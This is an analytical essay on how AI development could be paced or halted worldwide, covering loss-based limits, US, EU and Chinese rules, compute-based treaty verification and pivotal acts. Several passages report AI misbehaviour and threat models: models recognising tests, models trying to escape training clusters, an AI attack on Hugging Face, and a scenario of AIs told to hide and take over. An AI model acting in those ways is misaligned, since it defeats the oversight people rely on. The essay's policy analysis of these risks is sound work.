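Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the exchange of data but argues that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that it measures only pretraining, so it misses any gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's models using an Anthropic score for overall capability.

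| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable model in the table. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.

Companies could also cheat, because a limit on loss, unlike most tests, would give them a reason to score badly. Kaplan warns that a change in training methods could make the loss worse without weakening the model. For instance, a company could leave most computer code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later, and the model would then do badly on a test made of code. Even without cheating, companies are hard to compare because they use different training data and divide text into tokens differently.

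A limit on pretraining might make AI more dangerous by pushing companies towards reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and that flawed ones seem to have contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan notes that Anthropic's automated misalignment score fell as its pretrained models got bigger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. But he warns that the better models may be better at recognising tests, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

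Kaplan would combine loss with tests of the finished model, including tests of its ability to evade monitoring, and with measurements of how much AI speeds up research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants to track how much of model development AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. If a company had to stop after crossing any one of several limits, it would gain little by manipulating only one measure, but there would be more false alarms.

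However, measures of capability don't measure danger. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity. A limit at 0.70 might be years too early or already too late. But companies could agree on it beforehand, and reaching it would make them stop and examine their models.

### What the US government can block

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system.

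Officially, no such system exists. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. The government has authority and can impose penalties, but companies and the public can't see what threshold or safety standard it applies. Companies therefore struggle to prepare, and officials can easily block a model for reasons unrelated to safety or let a dangerous one through.

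Members of Congress have put forward three proposals that would make the government's powers more explicit. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft. The table also includes the principles for legislation in Amodei's November essay.

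| Proposal | Distinctive power | Main weakness as a way to stop superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator able to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | A company could train the model before seeking approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
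| Amodei's principles | Power to block training and internal use as well as release | Not yet a bill |

If Congress had passed the SAFE AI Act at the start of December 2026, most of it would not have taken effect until June 2028, 18 months later. Lifland and colleagues expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. Even if that forecast is several months too early, the capability loop might have sped up sharply before most of the law took effect.

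The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. This gives companies a good reason to prevent accidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Liability is a poor deterrent against extinction, however, because no one would be left to sue. The penalty for risking extinction has to apply when a company builds or trains without permission, before any harm occurs.

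### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union can remove a dangerous model from its market. Under the AI Act (2024), the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It may also fine developers that break the rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. But the Act largely excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market. A company could train a superintelligence in another country and use it internally without offering it to Europeans.

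A fine deters a company only if the expected cost exceeds the gain. Suppose a company with a turnover of €100 billion would earn €5 billion by releasing a model early. The largest possible fine is €3 billion, and if the company sees a 50% chance of paying it, the expected cost is €1.5 billion. A recall works better because it takes away some of the gain.

The AI Act also shows the problem with thresholds based on computing power. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 (2025) sets the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, some of them much less. As methods improve, dangerous models can fall below a threshold that once covered only the most advanced ones.

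China also controls access to the market. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The assessment mainly covers content, including political content. The measures don't apply to organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they wouldn't by themselves stop a laboratory from training an unaligned superintelligence. The Chinese government could presumably order a laboratory to stop, but its leaders would have to recognise the danger in time.

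### What has to be ready before the gap opens

The means to prevent an unaligned superintelligence must be in place before anyone can build one. Legal authority probably takes longest to establish. Regulators would need power over training and internal use as well as sales, staff who could recognise a dangerous training run, and a way to know that the run was happening. A duty to report large runs in advance would help, but a reporting threshold based only on computing power would have to fall as methods improved.

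Independent evaluators need to be inside companies already. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report. The review dealt mainly with how much AI was speeding up research, and it took nearly twice the minimum length of Anthropic's delay. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to employees', and OpenAI has committed to letting evaluators in.

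Giving evaluators access isn't enough if the company controls what evidence they may publish, as Anthropic did with METR. Anthropic's reason was legitimate, since the details might have helped other developers build more powerful AI. A regulator bound to secrecy could still receive the full evidence. Evaluators would also need a way to raise the alarm without the company's permission, and funding that the company couldn't cut off.

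Model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, need protection from theft. If a company decides not to launch a dangerous model, someone who steals the weights can still launch it. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and also plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its methods. Stolen methods could be as damaging as stolen weights if the thief had enough chips to use them.

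The model may also try to escape on its own. OpenAI now keeps its frontier training clusters disconnected from the internet and has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape. Companies need these defences before they train a more capable model, because they might not be able to undo even the first escape.

Safety researchers also need somewhere secure to work during a pause. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to halt many research tasks while it moved them to safer systems. It gave priority to safety and alignment work, but if a company had no secure systems ready, a pause could stop its alignment research too. Companies should also decide beforehand how many people and chips they will move to safety research, or they could spend the first weeks of a short pause arguing about it.

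Finally, somebody has to write the standard for deciding when the next level of capability may go ahead, and choose who will apply it. It is safer to settle what the standard requires while no company has a finished model waiting for approval. Anthropic required its reassigned engineers to meet written criteria before they returned to their old jobs, but it has so far said only that it must be satisfied with its progress on safety before its next pretraining run.

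## Could a worldwide halt be enforced, and for how long?

A country that stops alone gains only the time its rivals take to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but everyone else continued, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. If alignment takes longer than that, the halt has to be worldwide.

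Governments could probably enforce a worldwide halt for several years if America and China both wanted one. Keeping it going for decades would be much harder, because they would have to stop people from finding better algorithms as well as from using large numbers of chips.

### Why computing power is the point of control

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Only computing power is hard to hide, since anyone can carry an algorithm on a memory stick. The most advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories, most of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC and depend on ASML's chip-printing machines. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature (Peter Barnett of MIRI, *The Closing Window*, 2026), so a country shut out of this supply chain would struggle to replace it.

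Large training runs are also easy to notice. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Nvidia's H100, which many policy proposals use as a unit of measurement, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can spot a site of that size, and electricity companies know who is buying the power. By contrast, sixteen H100s need only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

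Running a finished model can take just a few chips, so governments are much more likely to catch someone training a dangerous model than someone using one. Deleting the model after training wouldn't reassure rivals, because nobody knows how to prove to them that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest openly available models fit into about one terabyte, and training leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett concludes that a halt should begin before anyone trains such a model.

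### Verification step by step

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues from MIRI's governance team shows what enforcement would involve, starting with finding the chips. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities it had declared to a new international body. The country would also have to update its list of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

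New chips are fairly easy to track because few factories make them. To find existing ones, investigators would use sales records, electricity use, intelligence and tip-offs from employees. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips would still matter after factories began making better ones, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the world's total.

Developers would then have to declare their larger training runs in advance. The rules depend on the number of operations:

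| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Developers could not get round this by training an existing model much further, because the limit for that is 10²³ operations. The limits are strict compared with recent training runs. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest runs at probably more than 10²⁶.

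Inspectors would check that owners were using the chips as declared. People could still use existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. At first they would need to be on site, but later chips might report their own activity through tamper-resistant hardware. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) also proposes building hard caps on computation into the chips, for running models as well as training them.

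Barnett warns that the monitoring technology must advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. If rivals didn't trust the technology, they could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm this. That would be convincing, but people would lose the AI services they already use, making the halt far more expensive.

The last step is responding to violations. The draft treaty starts with diplomacy and sanctions, and if those fail, it allows countries to disrupt a dangerous project by other means. They would need to notice the project early enough to stop it. Destroying all AI chips would give them more time, because a country that broke the agreement might need a decade to rebuild its industry. Scher and colleagues decided against this to keep the benefits of existing AI.

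The 16-chip limit works by making cheating slow. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A run of 10²² operations would take them about a week, 10²⁴ about two years, and 10²⁶ about two centuries.

Someone evading the halt could try to train a model on many small clusters linked over the internet. A hundred such clusters would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices and could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a week if the connections caused no delay. In practice, slow connections are a serious handicap, but companies keep publishing better methods for this kind of training. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

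### How better algorithms loosen the limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a fixed limit on computing power is *g*ᵗ times too loose after *t* years. If it falls threefold each year, the limit is 3⁵ = 243 times too loose after five years. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s could then take about ten months, instead of two centuries, to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

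The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a yearly factor of roughly two to six, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table shows how much this number matters. Its last column assumes that everyone else has stopped and that the rogue project's algorithms keep improving at the given rate.

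| Yearly fall in computing power needed | How much too loose a fixed limit is after five years | Time for a rogue project with 1% of the leader's computing power to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32 times | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 243 times | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 7,776 times | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 778 million times | 13 months |

The estimates vary so much partly because researchers have to decide which models are equally capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale and compares newer models with older ones that use the same computing power. The gains range from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year, with a median of about 0.4.

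Regulators could tighten the limits as algorithms improve, but not for long. If the computing power needed to train a given AI fell threefold each year, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years. Eventually regulators would have to monitor people's home computers. Scher and colleagues don't know whether that is possible, and think it would be wrong in any case.

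Progress may also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. That is equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Governments could see from a steady fall in the computing power needed that the halt was becoming unstable, but a jump might come without warning.

A halt could itself slow this erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 may have come from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more at larger scales. If so, much of the apparent progress in algorithms happened because computing budgets were growing about fourfold a year. A halt would stop that growth and leave researchers with fewer chips for experiments. If algorithmic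 progress slowed from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5, a fixed limit would be about 8 times too loose after five years instead of 243.

AI could raise the rate again by doing the research itself. The draft treaty lets people keep running existing models, which was a reasonable choice in 2025. But Scher and colleagues say that once AI can automate much of its own development, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Claude already leads a sizeable share of Anthropic's research, so a halt that began now would probably need stricter rules than the draft's.

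### Hidden sites, secret research and changes of government

Governments themselves might hide chips. A country that expected a halt could stockpile them, and few countries would want foreign inspectors in their military data centres. Even an honest government would have trouble proving it had no secret site. Rivals could get some reassurance without going inside, from satellite images, power use and sales records, but they would be more likely to miss a small site than a large one.

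Research is harder to monitor than chips. The draft treaty prohibits work that would make general AI more capable or help people evade inspection. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, so inspectors could interview them and notice if the best ones disappeared into a secret programme. Carlsmith thinks a determined government could deter most forbidden research within its own borders. It would have much more trouble doing so abroad. America might be confident that China wasn't building a giant data centre and still not know whether a small Chinese team was working on better algorithms. Surveillance thorough enough to rule this out would be frightening because of the power it would give whoever ran it.

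Some countries would refuse to join. America and China could offer them security and access to AI services, or threaten sanctions and refuse to sell them chips. This would probably persuade most of them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. Four exceptions are few for a treaty of that kind, but a halt on AI could fail if even one country built unaligned superintelligence.

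Members may also abandon a halt, particularly after a change of government. Suppose America and China each have a 5% chance per year of getting leaders who do so. The chance that both are still taking part is 60% after five years and 36% after ten. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap dozens of warships, lasted until Japan pulled out at the end of 1936. AI policy has changed faster. The Biden administration issued worldwide rules on chip exports in January 2025, and by May the Trump administration had announced that it wouldn't enforce them.

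Carlsmith concludes that, for at least a few years and perhaps much longer, a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody was building AI able to end the world. He has serious doubts that this confidence could last for decades. A halt of a few years might be long enough for the shorter waits in the simplified model of launch dates, but not for the 19-year wait that was best for civilisation in the model's main example. The first years of a halt would also be the most useful for alignment research.

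### Who would do the enforcing?

In October 2025 researchers and public figures published the Statement on Superintelligence, and tens of thousands of people signed it. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Requiring public support would address Häggström's complaint that nobody has asked the people put at risk. But the Statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or judge whether scientists agreed. Its supporters can reply that people often agree on an aim before they work out how to achieve it, and Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty to show how a ban could work.

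Under the treaty, America and China would run the halt through a council on which each has a veto. Neither government wants this today, and America would be giving up its lead. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will is missing, but think leaders would find it if they understood the danger. They suggest starting with easier steps, such as exchanging information. Rivals have agreed to intrusive inspections before, as America and the Soviet Union did in the START treaty of 1991 despite deep distrust. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

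The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. If the two countries fell out, the limits would stay the same while algorithms improved, and the halt could stop working without anyone formally leaving it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from MIRI's governance team, proposes a plan in two stages. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use it to begin an internationally coordinated "Halt". They could build the switch before they agreed that a halt was necessary, which makes the plan easier to accept. But they might then use it too late, since nobody knows how to recognise the last safe moment.

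Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should act early, first to prevent the developments that would be hardest to undo. A government that refuses inspections this year can allow them next year, but chips that have spread widely are difficult to gather up again, and better algorithms or the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, require new ones to report their location, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections later. These steps would be much less burdensome than a halt.

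Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that countries could restrain one another without a treaty. Each would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to giving a rival dominance, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. Carlsmith likes that this would grow out of existing rivalries and need no new world body. But he finds it dangerously unstable, because it would fail as soon as one country learned to defend its projects. It also relies on spies noticing progress in time, which would be hardest if it came from better algorithms. The threat of attack might work better as support for a treaty. Carlsmith suggests building approved data centres where rivals could easily strike them if the agreement broke down.

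Amodei's coalition of democracies would rely on its lead, so it would not need its rivals' trust either. The main objection is that a rival might see this as an attempt to dominate it, and respond by racing harder or starting a war. A supporter can reply that the coalition already has a peaceful way to apply pressure, because America and its partners control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. The American government began a new test of that leverage in November 2026.

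### The American rule on rented chips

America has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that some Chinese companies tried to get round the controls by ordering chips through affiliates abroad. When Washington tightened the rules in 2023, many began renting computing power from foreign data centres, especially in South-East Asia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule to stop companies from using rentals to get round the sales restrictions.

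Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will give companies based in China, or owned by parents based there, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives in a technical unit, is equivalent to about 758 H100s. At full speed, that many chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days, but would need more than four years for 10²⁶. The rule therefore obstructs frontier training but not smaller projects. The draft treaty's limit for unmonitored clusters is 47 times lower than this threshold.

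The rule also covers chips already abroad if a data centre starts using them for large Chinese customers. Suppliers must record how the centre checks its customers' identities and treat missing information as a warning sign, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule counts data centres together if they are linked closely enough to work as one. A company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected centres, but this would help with a large training run only if the company could train well over slow connections.

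Early signs suggest the rule will slow some Chinese developers. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and it expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another company, Z.ai, is behind schedule with its next flagship model, partly because of the rule and partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

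It is too early to know how strictly officials will apply the rule. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that officials will decide case by case. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

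A halt would need much tighter control than America's restrictions so far. America took four years to move from restricting sales to restricting rentals, while Chinese laboratories kept getting closer to American ones. Pressure on the supply chain also encourages China to build its own, so using that pressure to stay ahead now may leave America with less leverage to enforce a halt later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen at first, but that China's industry could become less vulnerable over time. Paul Triolo, a consultant, called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can support long training runs. If it can, America will lose some of its power to stop Chinese training, and a worldwide halt will depend more on China's consent.

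### Does humanity ever give up a powerful technology?

Humanity has sometimes forgone powerful technologies, though people who think a halt is hopeless often argue that it never does. But the best-known cases of restraint were easier than halting superintelligence would be, because anyone who went ahead had less to gain and was easier to catch.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, three years after President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons. America had little reason to keep them, because its nuclear weapons were a more reliable deterrent. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The convention did not provide for routine inspections, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed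 at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

The convention still did some good, since most countries have never built biological weapons. But a major power violated it for about two decades without losing the benefits of membership. Any halt that relies on promises about research would be at serious risk of similar violations, because a laboratory working on algorithms would be even easier to hide than one growing anthrax.

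The halt on human cloning has been more successful, but it is also an easier case. Scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and a Chinese team cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries prohibit cloning people, and nobody has proved that they have cloned a person. The incentive to do so is weak. Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts, few parents would accept such odds, and a country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait decades for any advantage. Cheating would be only partly visible, because a genetic test could identify a clone only after somebody suspected one.

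Germline editing, which makes genetic changes that a person's children can inherit, is cheaper and needs only a small team. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. No outsider had stopped him, and most learned of the experiment only after the birth. Scientists around the world condemned it, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. He could hope for fame but little money or power, and that was enough for him to break the norm. His violation did not threaten humanity's survival, but one involving superintelligence might.

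Mirror bacteria are the closest parallel to superintelligence in one respect, because scientists are trying to stop work on them before anyone can build them. Such bacteria would consist of mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and the bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror life, called in the journal *Science* for researchers not to make mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed they would be safe. They thought the technology was at least a decade away. Chemists can already make some useful mirror molecules without bacteria, so few people lose much by holding back. A secret project might be hard to spot, but it would have to solve many problems that nobody has publicly solved.

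| Technology | Incentive to build it | How visible cheating is | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Weak for America, stronger for the Soviet Union | Very hard to see | Most countries held back, but one great power cheated for about 20 years |
| Human cloning | Weak | Partly visible after a birth | No confirmed case |
| Germline editing | Moderate for an ambitious scientist | Hard to see before a birth | One scientist broke the norm and went to prison |
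| Mirror bacteria | Weak | Probably hard to see | Scientists called for restraint before anyone could build them |

The incentive to build superintelligence is far stronger than any in the table. Companies earn money from each step towards it, and governments fear what a rival could do with it. But a frontier training run is much easier to detect than a germ laboratory, as long as it needs a large data centre. Better algorithms are gradually removing that advantage, so a halt would be easiest to enforce if it began soon, though fewer people would be convinced that they need one than if it began later.

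## What would make it safe to stop holding back?

Suppose a worldwide halt works, and in 2035 one laboratory builds an aligned superintelligence. Lifting the restrictions at once, as many people would want, could be a fatal mistake, because a careless or hostile group could still build an unaligned one in 2036. It is safe to stop holding back only when something reliably prevents anyone from building an unaligned superintelligence.

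### Could we solve alignment and still lose?

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) argues that disaster could follow even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. Herd expects developers to make the first AGIs follow orders, partly because this looks easier than giving an AI good values and partly because people who run AI projects like having power. If nobody stops these systems from spreading, more and more people will own an AI that can improve itself. Eventually, one of these owners will tell their AI to hide, grow stronger and take over.

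Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Whoever attacks first probably wins, and the least scrupulous owner is the most likely to attack first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction. The danger grows with the number of owners. If each owner had a one in a thousand chance per year of ordering an attack, the yearly chance of an attack would be 0.5% with five owners and 63% with a thousand. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Herd thinks a handful of governments with superintelligences might also survive for a while, but not indefinitely.

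One reader saw a contradiction in this, arguing that if the first attack wins, a well-meaning owner could use the same advantage to stop anyone else from building a rival system. If no AI is strong enough to do that, an attacker couldn't hold on to its victory either. Herd agreed that the same abilities would serve both purposes but feared that well-meaning owners would delay using them. After the discussion, Herd thought the first groups with AGI would probably try to stop it from spreading, even at some risk.

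Other readers doubted that attacking is so much easier than defending, because the defenders would have AIs too, and far more resources between them than one rogue owner. Herd replied that a hidden attacker could build up its resources faster than owners who were reluctant to devote the whole economy to weapons, but conceded that nobody knows where the balance lies. The argument depends heavily on that balance, since the world could tolerate many owners if defence is easier, but perhaps not even a few if attack is.

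Every owner would also have superhuman advice. If fighting would probably end in disaster and cooperation would leave most of them better off, their AIs could tell them so. This advice helps only if a workable bargain exists, and Herd isn't sure one does. A bargain seems most likely among a few owners, who could share rapidly growing wealth and agree to keep others from joining them.

Herd hopes that the first people to control an AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits widely and use their AI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. They would then have time to work on an AI with good values. Even if this happened, most of the world would have to keep holding back after somebody had solved alignment.

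### MIRI's chain of conditions

In December 2017, MIRI set out what it thought would most likely have to happen for things to go well. It started from a good outcome and worked backwards:

1. A good long-run future requires **a stable period** in which people can work out what such a future would be. If they decide in a hurry, they may make a mistake that nobody can undo.
2. A stable period requires **an end to the acute risk period**, because people who expect a catastrophe at any moment will have to hurry.
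3. Ending that period requires **a protective technology**.
4. The likeliest way to get this technology in time is **an AGI that carries out a few specific tasks** in science and engineering.
5. That system should be **a minimal aligned AGI**.
6. Building it requires **an adequate project with a lead** long enough for substantial safety work, and developers who understand how their system solves problems.
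7. Such understanding requires **designs that are easy to understand and align**, which developers have to choose early. MIRI expected most other designs to need years of extra work.

"Minimal" means that the system should have only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* reports that some readers had taken the phrase to mean doing as little alignment work as possible, which is nearly the opposite of what MIRI wanted. Each extra capability is one more thing to align. If developers had an independent 98% chance of aligning each capability, they would have a 90% chance of aligning all of them if there were five, but only a 55% chance if there were thirty.

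Developers also shouldn't rely on the system staying weak. MIRI wanted a design that would work, or at least fail safely, if the AI turned out much smarter than intended. Ideally, the AI wouldn't even look for solutions to problems that its developers didn't want solved. A reader objected that there may be no such thing as a minimal AGI. Nobody builds a calculator that is slightly good at addition, because anyone who understands addition can build a perfect one, and intelligence might be similar.

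An adequate project needs money, tight security and a willingness to keep dangerous research private. It also needs what MIRI calls trustworthy command, which means that everyone in charge understands how hard and dangerous alignment is, and that managers without technical training won't stop the technical leaders from deleting the code or abandoning the project if they need to. The project also has to serve the common good with some humility, without rushing to carry out every idea its members find attractive. In 2017 MIRI believed no project met all these conditions.

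The chain describes the most likely route to success, without implying that success is likely. MIRI also thought other routes were possible. The last condition now looks especially hard to meet, because the most capable AI systems rely on neural networks that nobody fully understands.

MIRI has since changed its strategy again. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It turned to alignment around 2003. By December 2020, Soares thought the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) made its main aim an international halt until people understood these systems far better and could keep them out of malicious or careless hands. It had previously thought such an agreement even less likely than a technical solution. It changed its mind because alignment research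 was going badly and because politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than it had expected.

One reader was less pessimistic about alignment, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to it. That is a small sample from which to conclude that humans can't solve the problem. The reader added that great conceptual advances, such as Newton's and Darwin's, can seem to come from nowhere. A halt might therefore end much sooner than slow early progress on alignment would suggest.

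The new strategy still aims to end the acute risk period but relies on governments to do it. A treaty can hold off the danger only while countries enforce it, so the treaty still needs a way to end.

### One decisive act or many smaller ones?

A pivotal act is a single drastic step by one person, institution or AI that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safe one. Yudkowsky's deliberately alarming example is an AI that destroys the world's AI chips. He argues that nothing gentle would be enough, because an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He adds that if people could do the job without a powerful AI, they could do it today.

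*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) accepts that such acts are dangerous and concludes that no single group should plan one. A laboratory known to have such a plan would frighten its rivals, who would rush to carry out their own plans first. It would also have to employ people willing to violate property law and national borders, and its managers might reasonably wonder whether those people would turn on them.

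Critch prefers a pivotal process, in which many companies and states each make part of the change, to a pivotal act, such as one laboratory imposing the change on the world. For example, companies and states could make the internet much more secure and install equipment to shut down computers that appeared to be running rogue AIs. If each country installed its own part, people could correct mistakes before the whole world had changed.

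Yudkowsky replied that the process sounds less frightening mainly because it is vague. Critch hadn't explained who would run the equipment, how they would monitor every computer or what would happen to countries that refused. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to every process. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues specifies most of these details. It still allows force as a last resort, so a process can reduce coercion without eliminating it.

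A pivotal act has a worse legitimacy problem, because a few people nobody chose would decide for everyone. One commenter on Herd's essay pointed out that the act would be illegal and that no company seemed to be planning one. The commenter thought governments were more likely to try, but noted that America hadn't stopped the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb. An AI powerful enough to block every rival might also let its owner dominate the world permanently. According to another reply to Herd, preventing others from building AGI might be much easier than ruling the world. But the rest of the world would have to trust the owner to stop there.

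A process is preferable if there is time for it, but it is slow because many institutions have to agree on each step. If a halt has already provided several years, the case for one group acting alone becomes much weaker.

### When should a careful developer launch?

A developer might have to decide whether to launch its system before any such process is ready. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, calls this the deployment problem and compares it to racing through a minefield where a single mine endangers all the runners. The developer's own system may cause a catastrophe if it launches too soon, but a less careful developer may launch first if it waits.

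Suppose the developer's system has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe today, and another year of work would cut this to 4%. A rival's system has a 50% risk. The developer can launch now or after the year of work. The table shows the total risk of catastrophe from the two systems, counting only rival launches within that year. The numbers are invented.

| Chance that the rival tries to launch within the year | Launch now and stop the rival | Launch now but fail to stop the rival | Wait a year |
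|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 12.3% | 6.4% |
| 15% | 10% | 16.8% | 11.2% |
| 30% | 10% | 23.5% | 18.4% |

In the bottom row, for example, the rival causes a catastrophe with probability 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. If the developer waits, the chance of surviving both systems is 0.85 × 0.96, or 81.6%, which leaves a risk of 18.4%.

If the developer's AI is certain to stop the rival, launching now is safer once the chance of a rival launch exceeds 12.5%. If the AI can't stop the rival, waiting is always safer, because launching early increases the risk from the developer's own AI without reducing the risk from the rival's. In the bottom row, launching now is safer only if the AI has at least a 38% chance of stopping the rival. So a developer whose AI could cure diseases but not protect anyone from other AIs would have no safety reason to hurry.

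The developer can also make waiting safer. Karnofsky suggests sharing safety methods, making deals with rivals, supporting an international body to monitor projects, and using trustworthy AI to fix security flaws. In the bottom row, if shared methods cut the rival's risk from 50% to 20%, the total risk of waiting would be 9.8%, slightly less than the risk of launching now.

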